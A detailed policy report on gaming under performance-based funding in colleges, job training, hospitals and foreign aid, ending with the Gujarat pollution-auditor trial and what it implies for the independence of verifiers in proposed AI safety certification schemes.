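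Li and Kennedy followed 751 community colleges from 1990 to 2013. On average, performance funding did not change the number of certificates or associate degrees the colleges awarded. Li and Kennedy then sorted the formulas into four types, from small bonuses to long-lasting formulas that governed at least a quarter of state funding. Under the strongest type, colleges awarded more short certificates and fewer associate degrees. Higher Education Today's *Policy Brief Highlights Consequences of Performance-based Higher Education Funding* (2018) reports that formulas governing between 5% and 25% of funding raised the number of short certificates by an average of 71%, while those governing less than 5% had no effect.

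The strongest formulas also differed in other ways, such as paying extra for disadvantaged students, so Li and Kennedy can't attribute the whole effect to the money at stake. A college's totals also don't prove that it swapped degrees for certificates, since the people who earned the extra certificates may never have wanted a degree. In Tennessee, Li and Ortagus found more certificates but no fall in associate degrees, so the certificates seem to have added to degrees rather than replaced them.

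How much a swap would cost students depends on what the certificates are worth. Li and Kennedy summarise studies from four states that compared people who had earned a credential with people who had not:

| State | Short certificate, women | Short certificate, men | Associate degree, women | Associate degree, men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Washington | 2.8% lower earnings | No effect | 6.3% higher | 2.1% higher |
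| Michigan | No gain | No gain | 39% higher | 13% higher |
| Kentucky | 7% higher | 5% higher | 56% higher | 24% higher |
| North Carolina | $347 less per quarter | $279 less per quarter | 61% higher | 25% higher |

A degree takes longer, so some of this gap is expected. But in Kentucky, a short certificate raised a graduate's quarterly earnings by about $300, while an associate degree raised women's by $2,363. If the certificate takes one semester and the degree takes four, the degree still adds about $590 per semester, nearly twice as much as the certificate.

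Some certificates were worth more than these averages. In Washington, men with a certificate in protective services, which includes policing and firefighting, earned 22% more. A college that expanded that programme because of the formula would have done what the state wanted, but expanding a programme with no effect on earnings would probably have wasted students' time, unless they wanted the course for another reason.

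Washington's college board had another explanation for the growth in certificates that Hillman and colleagues found there. In a 2010 internal study cited by Li and Kennedy, it concluded that the growth came partly from better record-keeping and was concentrated in fields that led to better-paid jobs. In earlier years, some students may have qualified for a certificate but never received one. Filing the missing paperwork makes the count more accurate, but it also makes results appear to have improved since those years. The board ran the scheme and had an interest in defending it, but its explanation is plausible.

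To tell these cases apart, a state would need to know which credential each student set out to get, which credentials they got and when, whether they stayed in college afterwards, and how much they later earned. If colleges were steering students away from degrees, students who enrolled for a degree would leave with only a certificate more often than similar students did before the formula began. If colleges were catching up on paperwork, many of the new certificates would go to students who had completed the required courses before the formula began.

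### Easier grades and shorter degrees

Colleges set the requirements for passing a course or earning a degree, so they can also raise their results by lowering those requirements.

Lahr and colleagues heard about weaker standards from 59 of the people they interviewed:

| Change | Said it was happening | Said it might happen |
|---|---|---|
| Easier grading or coursework | 3 | 29 |
| Fewer requirements for a degree | 11 | 3 |
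| Less time in remedial courses | 1 | 3 |
| Rules that forgive bad grades | 2 | 1 |
| Advising students into easier courses | 1 | 0 |
| Other | 0 | 5 |

Only three of the 222 reported that grading or coursework was actually getting easier. An Ohio faculty member described the pressure as indirect, saying the university openly discussed which courses had high failure rates and praised those with low ones. An administrator at an Ohio community college had heard that other colleges planned to abolish failing grades but admitted not knowing of any with such a plan. A Tennessee dean said faculty feared having to water down their courses, although the college's leaders had rejected the idea.

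Retellings have overstated this evidence. The article in The Conversation describes the same interviews as showing that colleges were lowering academic standards. A later article, *Looking Inside the Black Box*, raises the same concern, but it comes from the same project, so it isn't independent confirmation.

There is better evidence that colleges shortened degrees. Indiana's community colleges cut courses from programmes that required more than 60 credits. They also began awarding an associate degree to every student who reached 60 credits, however often the student had changed subject. Managers in the system's central office said the formula was the reason. One said the colleges had been keeping students "here too long".

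Whether this was gaming depends on what the colleges cut. A student who has 75 credits after changing subjects twice may gain a lot from finally getting a degree. But if the colleges dropped a course that employers valued, the degree is worth less. Lahr and colleagues say that removing requirements may often be a good change.

Results in later courses can show whether grades still mean the same thing. Suppose 70 out of 100 students pass algebra, and 56 of them go on to pass statistics. After the funding formula begins, 80 pass algebra but still 56 pass statistics, although the statistics exam and the students' preparation haven't changed. The ten extra algebra passes probably came from easier grading. If 64 had passed statistics, the share of algebra passers who did so would have stayed at 80%, and an algebra pass would have meant as much as before. Exams that the college doesn't mark, such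 as the licensing exam for nurses, would be even better evidence because the college can't make them easier.

Interviews can't replace this kind of data. They can reveal how a formula might change behaviour, and faculty may notice standards falling years before it shows up anywhere else. But staff may exaggerate the threat from a policy they dislike, or keep quiet about their own grading. Ohio was revising its formula during the interviews, which may be why its staff reported the most side effects.

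### Money moving away from colleges with poorer students

A formula can also hurt disadvantaged students without any college gaming it. Suppose two universities, Hilltop and Riverside, each enrol 1,000 new students a year and share $10 million in state funding. Hilltop's students are mostly well prepared, and 700 of them graduate. Riverside takes students with weaker schooling and less money, and 350 graduate. If the state divides the money by enrolment, each university gets $5 million. If it divides the money by number of graduates, Hilltop gets $6.67 million and Riverside gets $3.33 million.

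Now suppose Riverside raises its graduates from 350 to 385 while Hilltop doesn't improve. Riverside's share rises only to $3.55 million, which is still 29% less than it got for enrolment. It has less to spend on tutors and advisers, although its students need them more than Hilltop's do.

Payments can be just as uneven between individual students. McKinney and Hagedorn (2017), whose work Li describes, calculated how much performance money each student earned for a large Texas community college district over six years. African American students, part-time students, students aged 20 or over and those who started in the lowest level of remedial maths earned the district significantly less. Students with Pell Grants were among those who earned it the most, so not every disadvantage reduced the payment. The district had a financial incentive to avoid the students who earned it less, but these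 figures don't show that it did so.

This especially worries people who study historically Black colleges and universities (HBCUs), which opened to teach Black students when most other colleges excluded them. Burmicky, Clarke and Anderson (2024), in *Historically Black Colleges and Universities and Performance-Based Funding*, give the example of Tennessee State University, the only public HBCU in a state that ties a very large share of college funding to outcomes. Its operating funding grew by 8% between 2010–11 and 2018–19, while Austin Peay State University's grew by 52%. These figures don't show how much of the difference came from the formula rather than other causes, such as changes in enrolment.

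Li describes a broader comparison by Hillman and Corral (2018) of minority-serving institutions, which include HBCUs. After states adopted performance funding, these colleges received less per student than minority-serving institutions in states without it. But on average their funding did not fall relative to other colleges in their own states, which should have gained if the formula was shifting money between colleges. In Ohio and Tennessee, where the stakes were highest, their funding fell on both comparisons. They gained in some other states. The evidence that these colleges lost money is therefore reasonably strong for Ohio and Tennessee, but not for the country as a whole.

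States also underfunded HBCUs long before they began paying colleges for results. Maryland, which Burmicky and colleagues list among the states that fund colleges by other methods, agreed to give its four HBCUs $577 million to settle a lawsuit over unequal treatment. Formulas that start from unequal budgets could widen the funding gap, but they didn't create it.

Colleges with fewer advantages may also improve less under the formulas. Birdsall found that Indiana's graduation rates rose only at universities that depended less on state money. Favero and Rutherford (2020), in *Will the Tide Lift All Boats?*, studied colleges nationwide and found that formulas governing basic funding tended to raise graduation and retention rates most at colleges that were already well placed. They also found that graduation rates were more likely to fall at HBCUs than at other colleges, and they call their findings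 "somewhat mixed". The pattern has at least two possible causes. Poorer colleges may lack the money to help more students graduate, or richer ones may find it easier to attract students who would graduate anyway.

A state could measure the formula's own effect on budgets fairly easily. Each year it could calculate what every college would have received under the old rules with its current enrolment, and compare that with what the college actually received. If Tennessee State's funding would also have grown by only 8% under the old rules, the formula did not cause the slow growth. But a college that loses money may also lose students, and the calculation would miss this effect because lower enrolment would reduce funding under either set of rules.

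## Which payment rules reduced gaming

States responded to these problems by rewriting their formulas. Many began paying extra for disadvantaged students, and some paid for progress before graduation or limited how much a college could lose. Researchers have tested the extra payments fairly thoroughly but have hardly tested the other changes. Evidence from job training, hospitals and foreign aid fills some of the gaps. None of these rules stopped gaming altogether, and a rule that reduced one kind of gaming often made another kind easier.

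### How large an equity premium has to be

An equity premium should make a college less inclined to turn away students who might not graduate. Suppose a university has one place left and two applicants. Anna is well prepared and has an 80% chance of graduating. Ben comes from a low-income family, went to a weak school and has a 40% chance. If the state pays $10,000 per graduate, the university can expect $8,000 from Anna and $4,000 from Ben. Ben brings in as much as Anna only if the state pays $20,000 for his degree, which is a premium of 100%. In general,

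premium needed = (Anna's chance of graduating ÷ Ben's chance of graduating) − 1

This table keeps Anna's chance at 80% and varies Ben's:

| Ben's chance of graduating | Expected payment, no premium | With a 40% premium | With an 80% premium | Premium needed to match Anna's $8,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | $7,000 | $9,800 | $12,600 | 14% |
| 60% | $6,000 | $8,400 | $10,800 | 33% |
| 50% | $5,000 | $7,000 | $9,000 | 60% |
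| 40% | $4,000 | $5,600 | $7,200 | 100% |
| 20% | $2,000 | $2,800 | $3,600 | 300% |

Tennessee's 2010 formula paid universities 40% extra for low-income and adult students, and by fiscal 2020 the premium was 80%. At 40%, the university does better by admitting Ben only if his chance of graduating is above 57%. At 80%, the threshold is 44%. Gándara and Rutherford's *Mitigating unintended impacts?* (2018) reports that some college officials in Tennessee thought the 40% premium was too small to make these students a priority.

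The premium has to be larger if Ben costs more to teach. If he needs $2,000 of extra tutoring and advice, the university breaks even only at a premium of 150%. But the choice between Anna and Ben arises mainly at selective universities. A university with empty places can admit both and may need no premium.

Indiana paid a flat sum instead of a percentage. *New Research on Equity Provisions in State Performance Funding Policies* (Kelchen, 2018) reports that a college got $23,000 when a student finished a degree in four years and a $6,000 bonus when a low-income student earned a bachelor's degree. Counting only these two payments, an applicant who isn't low-income and has a 50% chance of finishing on time is worth $11,500 on average. A low-income applicant with a 50% chance of ever finishing brings in an average of $3,000 from the bonus, and therefore needs only a 37% chance of finishing on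 time to be worth as much, which is 13 percentage points lower.

Premiums also encourage a new kind of cream-skimming, because the state pays the same premium for every low-income graduate, regardless of how well prepared the student was. With a 40% premium, a low-income applicant with an 80% chance of graduating brings the university an expected $11,200, twice as much as Ben. The university earns the most by competing for the strongest low-income applicants, and it can still reject Ben.

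### What the premiums did

Gándara and Rutherford compared 187 public universities whose states paid premiums at some point between 1993 and 2014 with 64 universities that had performance funding but no premiums. They estimated how enrolment changed with each year that a premium lasted. A dagger marks the statistically significant results:

| Change per year of the premium | Low-income premium | Minority premium | Both premiums |
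|---|---|---|---|
| Low-income share of students (percentage points) | +0.18† | −0.07 | +0.30† |
| Number of Hispanic students | +0.8% | +0.7% | +1.9%† |
| Number of Black students | +0.7% | −1.7%† | −2.9%† |

The gains for low-income students were small. At 0.18 percentage points a year, a premium would raise their share by 1.8 points in ten years, at universities where that share averaged about 62%. The study's text gives a gain of 9.3 percentage points from premiums of any kind, but its results show only about 0.09 points a year.

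Black enrollment declined each year under minority premiums. It also fell by about 8% as soon as a state introduced a low-income premium. Gándara and Rutherford suggest that universities may have recruited other students who earned them the same money, though they did not test this explanation. For example, if a formula treats all minority students as one group, a university can collect the premium by recruiting whichever minority is easiest to attract.

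Some evidence suggests that premiums made admissions less selective. Universities with a minority premium enrolled students with SAT scores about 10 points lower, on a scale that goes up to 1,600. Higher Ed Dive describes a study that linked each extra percentage point of funding at stake to a 0.9-point rise in entering students' 25th-percentile score. By these figures, a minority premium would roughly cancel the effect of putting 11% of funding at stake, though the comparison is loose because the studies used different methods. However, Gándara and Rutherford found no effect of the premiums on admission rates except where a state paid both kinds.

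Kelchen studied the same question at about the same time. Many earlier studies had grouped colleges with no performance funding together with colleges whose formulas had no premiums, so he compared colleges with premiums to each group separately. He concluded that premiums can at least weaken the incentive to enrol fewer disadvantaged students. But his findings were nearly the reverse of Gándara and Rutherford's. *The Impact of Performance Funding Policy Design on College Access and Selectivity* points out that Kelchen found premiums raised the share of Black students but not the shares of other minority students or low-income students.

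A 2020 review by Ortagus and colleagues concluded that equity provisions offset some of the harm from performance funding, but later studies have been less encouraging. The 2021 version of *The Impact of Performance Funding Policy Design* found that enrolment of minority, low-income and adult students at 581 universities did not change, whether or not the formula paid extra for them. At the most selective universities, low-income enrolment fell even where the state paid a premium for low-income students. The only favourable evidence was that minority enrolment fell at colleges serving many minority students if the formula left out race.

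Amy Li and Yimeng Liu examined 26 states that paid a bonus for low-income students between 2007 and 2020. They found no effect on the number or share of new students with Pell Grants at public universities, according to the American Educational Research Association (AERA, 2023). Li found it reassuring that enrolment did not fall. That would favour the bonuses if enrolment would have fallen without them, but the 581-university study found no general fall where there were no bonuses.

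Li and Liu also looked at three states that offered scholarships directly to students who could show financial need. The number of new Pell-eligible students rose by 9%, and their share of new students rose by 3.9 percentage points. The researchers could not rule out other causes, but paying students seems to have raised Pell-eligible enrollment more than paying universities did.

Community colleges admit nearly everyone, so a premium there would have to work mostly by getting colleges to help students finish. Rosinger and colleagues report that Kelchen's *Exploring the Relationship Between Performance-Based Funding Design and Underrepresented Student Enrollment* (2019) found no general effect of performance funding on these colleges' enrolment of minority, low-income or adult students.

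In their 2021 national study, Ortagus and colleagues found that premiums for minority graduates did not raise the number of bachelor's or associate degrees that minority students earned. Premiums for adult graduates did raise the number of bachelor's degrees that adults earned, by just over 9% after five years. The adult result rests on very little data, however. The researchers counted only adult premiums that began in 2014 or later, and their data ended in 2019, so the five-year figure can come only from premiums that started in 2014.

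Some of their estimates also show minority students earning about 15% more certificates and adults about 14% more under premiums. The authors advise caution because the increase did not appear in their main results. It would still fit the earlier pattern, since a college can collect a premium sooner for a certificate than for a degree.

Ohio is a harder test because it tied so much money to results and paid extra for minority graduates. *Incentivizing Equity?* (2023), the full study behind the results reported in The Conversation, found that the gap between minority students and others still widened in bachelor's degrees in Ohio and in certificates in Tennessee. Tennessee paid its premiums for low-income and adult students, so its result is weaker evidence on whether a premium based on race can work.

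Premiums may have stopped some universities from becoming more selective, but they probably did not bring many more disadvantaged students into college. One explanation is that most premiums were too small, as the example of Anna and Ben suggests. The national studies can't confirm this because they recorded whether a state had a premium but not its size. Some states also had other aims. Officials in Colorado and Texas told Gándara that they used premiums partly to send money to particular colleges, either to win their support for the formula or to protect their budgets. Premiums could achieve those aims without changing whom colleges admitted.

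### Adjusting scores for harder cases

Risk adjustment compares each result with what one would expect for that particular case. Anna had an 80% chance of graduating, so the university earns 0.2 points if she graduates and loses 0.8 if she drops out. Ben had a 40% chance, so it earns 0.6 points if he graduates and loses 0.4 if he doesn't. Either student brings the university zero points on average, so it gains nothing by choosing Anna over Ben and can raise its expected score only by improving a student's chances.

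This works only if the state estimates the chances correctly. Suppose it thinks every low-income student has a 40% chance, but the university can tell from an interview that some have 60% and others 20%. The university will gain an average of 0.2 points on each stronger student and lose an average of 0.2 on each weaker one. As with a premium, it has a reason to choose the strongest students in the group.

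American job training provides a good test of payment rules. Under the Job Training Partnership Act (JTPA), which ran from 1983 to 2000, the federal government paid local agencies to train poor and unemployed people and rewarded agencies that met targets for getting them into work. It adjusted the targets for the kinds of people an agency enrolled, and sometimes changed the adjustments. Each change made some groups more attractive to agencies and others less so.

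*Curbing Creamskimming*, by Courty, Kim and Marschke, found that caseworkers responded to the adjustments by enrolling more people from the groups that had become more attractive. These additional people tended to have weaker results than the members of those groups who would have been enrolled anyway, because agencies had been taking the strongest members first. The paper concluded that the adjustments reduced cream-skimming between groups but left room for it within each group.

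Hospitals can still select healthier patients even when their results are carefully adjusted for risk. New York and Pennsylvania published risk-adjusted death rates for heart bypass surgery in the early 1990s. *Is More Information Better?* (Dranove et al., 2003) found that operations shifted towards healthier patients and that sicker patients fared worse. Doctors can see that a patient is frail even if the record doesn't show it, so they can avoid risks that the adjustment misses.

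Risk adjustment also gives people a reason to make their cases look harder. The American government pays private Medicare insurers more for members with more recorded illnesses. Geruso and Layton, in *Upcoding* (2020), estimated that people in these private plans had risk scores 6% to 16% higher than the same people would have had in the government's own plan. A college could similarly classify more of its new students as unprepared.

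Adjusting for a hospital's patients or a college's students does not fix poor results caused by a shortage of money. Chicago Policy Review's *Paying for Equity* (2015) describes a proposal by Cheryl Damberg and colleagues for paying doctors and clinics. The funder would calculate payments as usual, then move some of the money to providers that do well with disadvantaged patients. This would direct money to good clinics in poor areas, but it would do little for a clinic that performs badly because it can't afford enough nurses.

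Gándara and Rutherford mention a proposed form of risk adjustment for colleges, in which the funding formula would account for the students each college enrols.

### Paying for progress before graduation

A state can also pay part of the money when students pass milestones. Suppose it splits the $10,000 into $2,500 for reaching 15 credits, $2,500 for reaching 30 and $5,000 for the degree:

| | Chance of 15 credits | Chance of 30 credits | Chance of a degree | Expected payment |
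|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 95% | 90% | 80% | $8,625 |
| Ben | 75% | 60% | 40% | $5,375 |

Ben now needs a premium of only 60% to match Anna, down from 100%. The college also gets some of the money in his first year, when it has to pay for his tutor. But once Ben has 30 credits, getting him to graduate is worth $5,000 to the college instead of $10,000. Milestones make it less costly to admit weaker students by reducing the reward for helping them finish.

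Washington's community colleges are the main test of milestone payments, and they earned more points without their students making much more progress. The bonuses were too small for this to be a fair trial of large payments, but the results suggest that milestones won't prevent gaming by themselves, particularly since colleges decide who passes the courses that count.

Job training had a more basic problem with early results. JTPA's targets mostly measured whether people had jobs, and what they earned, when they left the programme or soon afterwards, but the programme was meant to raise their earnings for years. Heckman, Heinrich and Smith found in *The Performance of Performance Standards* that these short-run measures were only weakly related to long-run gains. Sometimes the relationship was negative, so better scores went with smaller gains.

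This can happen because the measures counted jobs that people would have found anyway. Say Carla has a 70% chance of finding work without training and 75% with it, while David's chance rises from 20% to 45%. Carla looks like the better client because she is more likely to end up with a job, but the training raises David's chance five times as much. People who take a long course may also earn little at first and much more later.

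Heckman and colleagues found that agencies responded to the targets, but that cream-skimming made little difference to how much good the programme did overall. This makes sense if scores barely predict who benefits from training, because choosing people with high expected scores is then a bit like choosing at random. Cream-skimming can still be unfair to the people the agency turns away.

A funder should check whether milestones predict the final result before paying for them, and keep checking afterwards. Courty and Marschke, in *A General Test of Gaming*, propose comparing how closely a measure tracks the true goal before and after it starts to count for rewards. If it tracks the goal less closely afterwards, people are probably gaming it. They found evidence of this in a public-sector organisation. The method amounts to a direct test of Goodhart's law, and it would work for an AI safety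 score if someone had good data on actual harm. But it needs a reliable measure of the true goal, which funders often lack.

### Deadlines and pass marks

JTPA agencies had to meet their targets by the end of each year and had some choice about when to close a client's case. *An Empirical Investigation of Gaming Responses to Explicit Performance Incentives* (Courty and Marschke, 2004) found that agencies timed these closures to increase their awards.

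Suppose the target is for 60% of closed cases to end in a job. In June the Eastside agency has closed 100 cases, 63 of them with jobs, and has 15 more clients who have finished training without finding work. It can close five of these cases and still reach 63 out of 105, or exactly 60%, so it leaves the other ten open until the new year begins. The Westside agency has also closed 100 cases, but only 50 ended in jobs, and it too has 15 clients who have finished training without finding work. It will miss the target whatever it does, so it closes all 15 cases at once to keep them out of next year's figures.

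Courty and Marschke tested whether managing the figures was harmless bookkeeping and found that it reduced what the programme achieved. It takes up time that staff could spend on clients.

A pass mark makes this gaming worthwhile, since one more job can decide whether the agency gets an award. If the government instead paid a fixed sum for each person in work, an agency would earn nothing by moving a failed case from June to July. It could still gain by keeping a case open until the client found work, but the choice of month would matter much less. College formulas that pay for each degree already avoid the worst of this problem. Courty and Marschke, in *The JTPA Incentive System*, treat what to measure, when to measure it and who measures it as parts of a scheme's design.

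Hospitals in England faced even stronger pressure to meet pass marks. In the early 2000s the government set maximum waiting times, published star ratings of hospitals and threatened to replace managers whose hospitals failed. In *Did "Targets and Terror" Reduce Waiting Times in England for Hospital Care?* (2008), Propper and colleagues compared England with Scotland, which had a similar health service but did not adopt this regime. They found that the targets reduced long waits for planned treatment. In later work they found little sign that hospitals had shortened waits by neglecting other care.

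Other evidence shows plenty of gaming. *What's Measured Is What Matters* (Bevan and Hood, 2006) describes emergency departments that had to deal with patients within four hours of arrival. Some left people waiting in ambulances outside until staff were ready, so the clock would start later. Ambulance services had to reach most life-threatening calls within eight minutes, and some altered their recorded times. One eye hospital met its target for new patients by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments, which had no target. At least 25 patients lost their sight over two years as a result.

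Hospitals could shorten waits while also cheating on the targets. The targets worked better than most college formulas partly because patients value a shorter wait in itself, whereas a certificate is valuable only for what it leads to. Managers could also shorten waits fairly quickly by scheduling more operations. Even so, the eye hospital shows that a strong target can seriously harm work that nobody measures.

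Bevan and Hood recommend having outsiders check the records and making the measurement less predictable, so that managers can't prepare for a known week or threshold. Unpredictable measurement should make gaming harder, but it would also make it harder for an honest hospital to know what the government wants. Propper and colleagues' comparison with Scotland did not test unpredictable measurement.

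Lessons from one health system may not carry over to another. *How Financial and Reputational Incentives Can Be Used to Improve Medical Care* (Roland and Dudley, 2015) concludes that the effect of a performance payment depends on how doctors are already paid. For instance, a bonus for checking blood pressure might matter less to a doctor who already gets a fee for every visit than to one on a fixed salary.

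### Judging colleges against their own past

Another option is to compare each college with its own earlier results. If Hilltop's graduation rate stays at 70% and Riverside's rises from 35% to 38.5%, Riverside earns the reward. Under a formula that pays for each graduate, Hilltop would still receive far more. Rewarding improvement should help colleges with poorer students and reduce the advantage of colleges that tightened admissions years ago.

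The Education Trust's *Re-Imagining Outcomes-Based Funding* (2021) recommends rewarding gradual progress and giving colleges a grace period before they lose money, according to WCER's *Outcomes-Based Funding Models Need to be Made More Equitable*. Both ideas are reasonable, but neither has a track record showing whether it reduces gaming.

Colleges might exploit a reward for improvement. Suppose the state pays $100,000 for each percentage point above last year's graduation rate and takes nothing back when the rate falls. A college that alternates between 50% and 53% collects $300,000 every second year without improving overall. It could do this by processing some students' graduation papers late, much as the job-training agencies delayed closing cases. A small college might get the same money by luck, because its rate varies a lot from year to year.

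The state could avoid this by deducting money for declines or by averaging results over several years. Even then, a college that hears about the scheme early would have a reason to do badly in its baseline year. It could also raise its graduation rate by admitting stronger students, unless the formula combines improvement with risk adjustment.

### Stable rules and limits on losses

Stable rules give colleges time to improve, which matters because graduation rates change slowly. Favero and Rutherford note that at many colleges, the best predictor of this year's rate is last year's. Gándara and Rutherford's results for premiums also support stable rules, since the gains for low-income and Hispanic students grew the longer a premium lasted, although the losses among Black students under minority premiums grew too.

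Stability also gives people time to learn how to game the rules. Gándara and Rutherford cite research on hospital performance pay in which early gains soon faded. No study of colleges has compared gaming under stable and changing formulas. A state could at least promise to keep its payment rates unchanged for several years while reserving the right to revise a measure that colleges are exploiting.

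Limits on how much funding a college can lose, such as Kentucky's, protect students at colleges that would otherwise have to make sudden cuts, and they reduce the pressure to game. They also weaken the reward for real improvement. Suppose no college can lose more than 2%, and Riverside would otherwise lose 6%. If it improves enough to reduce that to 4%, it still loses 2%, the same as if it had not improved.

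Some governments have given up on performance payments and gone back to fixed payments or taken the work back in-house. Koning and Heinrich (2013) report that performance-based contracts with private welfare and employment services can raise measured results but often distort what the providers do. Part of their point is that getting the incentives right is hard even for an experienced buyer.

### What foreign aid adds

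Foreign aid has produced the largest number of favourable studies. Under payment by results, a donor pays a government, charity or clinic only after it achieves an agreed result. Britain's Girls' Education Challenge, for example, had a budget of £300 million and funded 37 projects in 18 countries. For fifteen of them, payment of 10% to 20% of their costs depended mostly on girls' learning and attendance. A project that missed its targets lost all of that money, and one that beat them earned a bonus.

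Maren Duvendack's 2017 review for Britain's aid department, DFID, *Semi-systematic review to understand Payments-by-Results mechanisms in developing countries*, found 100 studies good enough to include. Most reported that the scheme they examined had raised the result it paid for. Encouragingly, the studies with weaker methods were no more favourable than the rigorous ones. But Duvendack warned that journals and researchers may be less likely to publish failures.

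Duvendack's *Payment-by-Results for health interventions in low- and middle-income countries* later examined 81 health studies more closely. Most results were again positive, but only 30 studies had a low risk of bias. The review counted how many studies found an effect, which gives little information about the size of the effects.

About 60% of the evidence concerned outputs, such as vaccinations given, condoms sold or visits to a clinic. This may explain why aid looks much better than college funding. A clinic can vaccinate more children next month if it hires a nurse, whereas a college has to wait years for more graduates and can't make students stay. Vaccination is also a good thing to pay for because medical trials have shown that it prevents disease, but more visits to a clinic may not make anyone healthier.

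These studies mainly measured whether the paid-for result went up, which is a serious weakness for judging gaming, because a clinic that exaggerates its records will also report an increase. DFID stressed that donors need strong data to verify results and that they tend to underestimate the cost of collecting it. It also wanted researchers to compare payment by results with other ways of paying for the same work. Without that comparison, it is hard to know whether clinics improved because payment depended on results or because they had more money.

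*Learning lessons for education from the use of results-based financing* (Peter, Redpath and Savell, 2021) draws on the same kind of health schemes to advise schools. It emphasises giving staff feedback, supervision and training alongside the payments, and letting them decide how to spend what they earn. Washington's college staff lacked that kind of feedback.

### The features compared

| Feature | Sector | Strength of evidence | Effect on gaming | Side effect |
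|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equity premium | Colleges | Moderate; several national studies that disagree | May have limited tighter admissions; little or no gain in enrolment | Favours the strongest students in the group; fewer Black students in one study |
| Targets adjusted for client group | Job training | Fairly strong, from one programme | Less cream-skimming between groups | Cream-skimming continues within groups |
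| Risk adjustment | Health care | Fairly strong | Incomplete; surgeons still shifted towards healthier patients | Insurers record more illnesses |
| Risk adjustment | Colleges | **Recommended only, not tested** | Unknown | Colleges could classify more students as unprepared |
| Payment for milestones | Colleges | Weak; mainly Washington, with a tiny stake | No reduction found | Smaller reward for the final degree |
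| Payment for early results | Job training | Strong | Scores said little about long-run gains | Rewards helping people who would have found work anyway |
| Pass mark with a deadline | Job training | Strong | More gaming; agencies timed case closures | Less benefit from the programme |
| Pass mark with severe penalties | English hospitals | Strong on waiting times; documented cases of gaming | More gaming, alongside real cuts in waits | Harm to care that had no target |
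| Unpredictable measurement | English hospitals | **Recommended only, not tested** | Should make gaming harder | Less clarity about what the government wants |
| Reward for improvement over the past | Colleges | **Recommended only, not tested** | Unknown | Colleges could manipulate the starting point or the timing |
| Grace period | Colleges | **Recommended only, not tested** | Unknown | Delays any reward for improving |
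| Stable rules | Colleges | Weak | Unknown; some premium effects grew over time | Flaws last longer |
| Limits on losses | Colleges | In use, but not tested for gaming | Should reduce the pressure to game | No reward for improving below the limit |
| Payment for outputs | Foreign aid | Many studies, of uneven quality | Rarely measured | High cost of checking results |

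## Who does the measuring, and who pays them

Every payment rule depends on someone recording the results honestly. Colleges mark most of their own students' work, and job-training agencies decided when to close their own cases. The schemes for AI would rely on outside verifiers, but in most versions the developer would hire and pay them. The best evidence on whether auditors report honestly when paid this way comes from a randomized trial of factory-pollution auditors in India.

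### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

In 1996 the High Court of Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, set up a system of yearly environmental audits for highly polluting plants. Each plant hired and paid its own auditor. The auditor visited for about a day in each of three seasons, measured pollution in the plant's air and wastewater, and sent a report to the plant and the state regulator. For *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the regulator to compare this system with a different one.

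Under the usual system, audit teams needed technical degrees and had to renew their certificates every two years, and no firm could audit the same plant more than three years in a row. But the regulator barely looked at the reports because officials assumed they were wrong. An honest audit of a textile plant, the most common kind of plant in the study, cost about 40,000 rupees to carry out. Plants paid about 24,000 on average, and some auditors would sell a report for 10,000 (about $200). At those prices, many auditors can't have taken all the measurements they reported.

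The regulator could also strike off an auditor that filed a false report and cancel its reports on other plants. Ball's main safeguard for AI is very similar, since every developer loses its legal protection if its certifier loses its licence. In Gujarat the threat did not keep auditors honest, presumably because they didn't expect the regulator to carry it out.

The trial covered 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. About half kept the usual system. For the others, the researchers made four changes:

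1. They assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept it.
2. A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover a proper audit and a modest profit.
3. Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to re-measure a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
4. In the second year, auditors earned more for accuracy. The most accurate half got 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter got 40,000 and the least accurate quarter got 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

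The researchers scored accuracy by subtracting the college's reading from the auditor's and dividing the difference by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely readings vary. If an auditor reported 100 units of a pollutant, the college found 150 and the standard deviation was 100, the auditor scored −0.5 for that pollutant. They then averaged the scores for water and for air, giving the two equal weight.

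Under the usual system, auditors falsely reported 29% of readings as within the legal limit, often placing them just below it. Misreporting was worst for particulates, which include soot and dust. Auditors reported that 7% of plants broke the limit, but Duflo and colleagues found that 59% did.

The changes cut false passes by 23 percentage points, to about 6%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported more truthfully under the new rules. The difference therefore came from the rules, not from replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones.

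About six months after the last audits, a separate survey found that average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new system. If pollution levels followed a bell curve, a drop of that size would move a plant from the 50th percentile to about the 42nd. The dirtiest plants made the biggest cuts, which makes sense because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for them.

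The researchers tested the four changes as a package, so nobody knows how much each one contributed. Some evidence from outside the randomized comparison suggests that paying for accuracy helped. The researchers also argue that each change depends on the others. A higher fee achieves little if plants can still bribe auditors and nobody checks the auditors' work. Re-checks are weak if plants still choose their auditors, because auditors can still win business by being lenient. Random assignment fails if the fee is too low to pay for the measurements. This reasoning is plausible, but it means that a government that copies only one of the changes can't count on the same results.

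The evidence is also limited because the trial lasted two years in one state. The researchers raised the money for the pool themselves, so the trial didn't show who would pay for such a system permanently. Plants also knew their audit dates in advance and could run their filters harder on those days.

### Why a larger reward needs a more independent verifier

A plant in Gujarat wanted a good report mainly to avoid penalties. A developer under one of the proposed AI schemes would also want one in order to win a contract, a subsidy or protection from lawsuits, and could pay much more for it.

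Suppose a verifier has ten clients and expects to earn $5 million from each over the next few years. One of them fails its safety assessment. If the verifier reports the failure, the client will leave and the verifier will lose $5 million. If it passes the client and the government finds out, the verifier will lose its licence and the whole $50 million. A verifier that cared only about money would lie if the chance of getting caught were below 10%.

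Now suppose the certificate brings legal protection worth $200 million, and the developer signals that it will buy $20 million of consulting from a verifier it likes. The verifier now loses $25 million by being honest, and lying is profitable as long as the chance of getting caught is below 50%. The government would have to check far more often to keep the verifier honest, or stop the developer from choosing and rewarding its verifier.

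Finance offers some evidence that bias grows with the money involved. Duflo and colleagues describe a study in which Strobl and Xia looked at companies rated by two credit agencies, one paid by the companies and the other by investors. The gap between the two ratings was wider when the company-paid agency seemed to have more business at stake.

### The rules for AI verifiers

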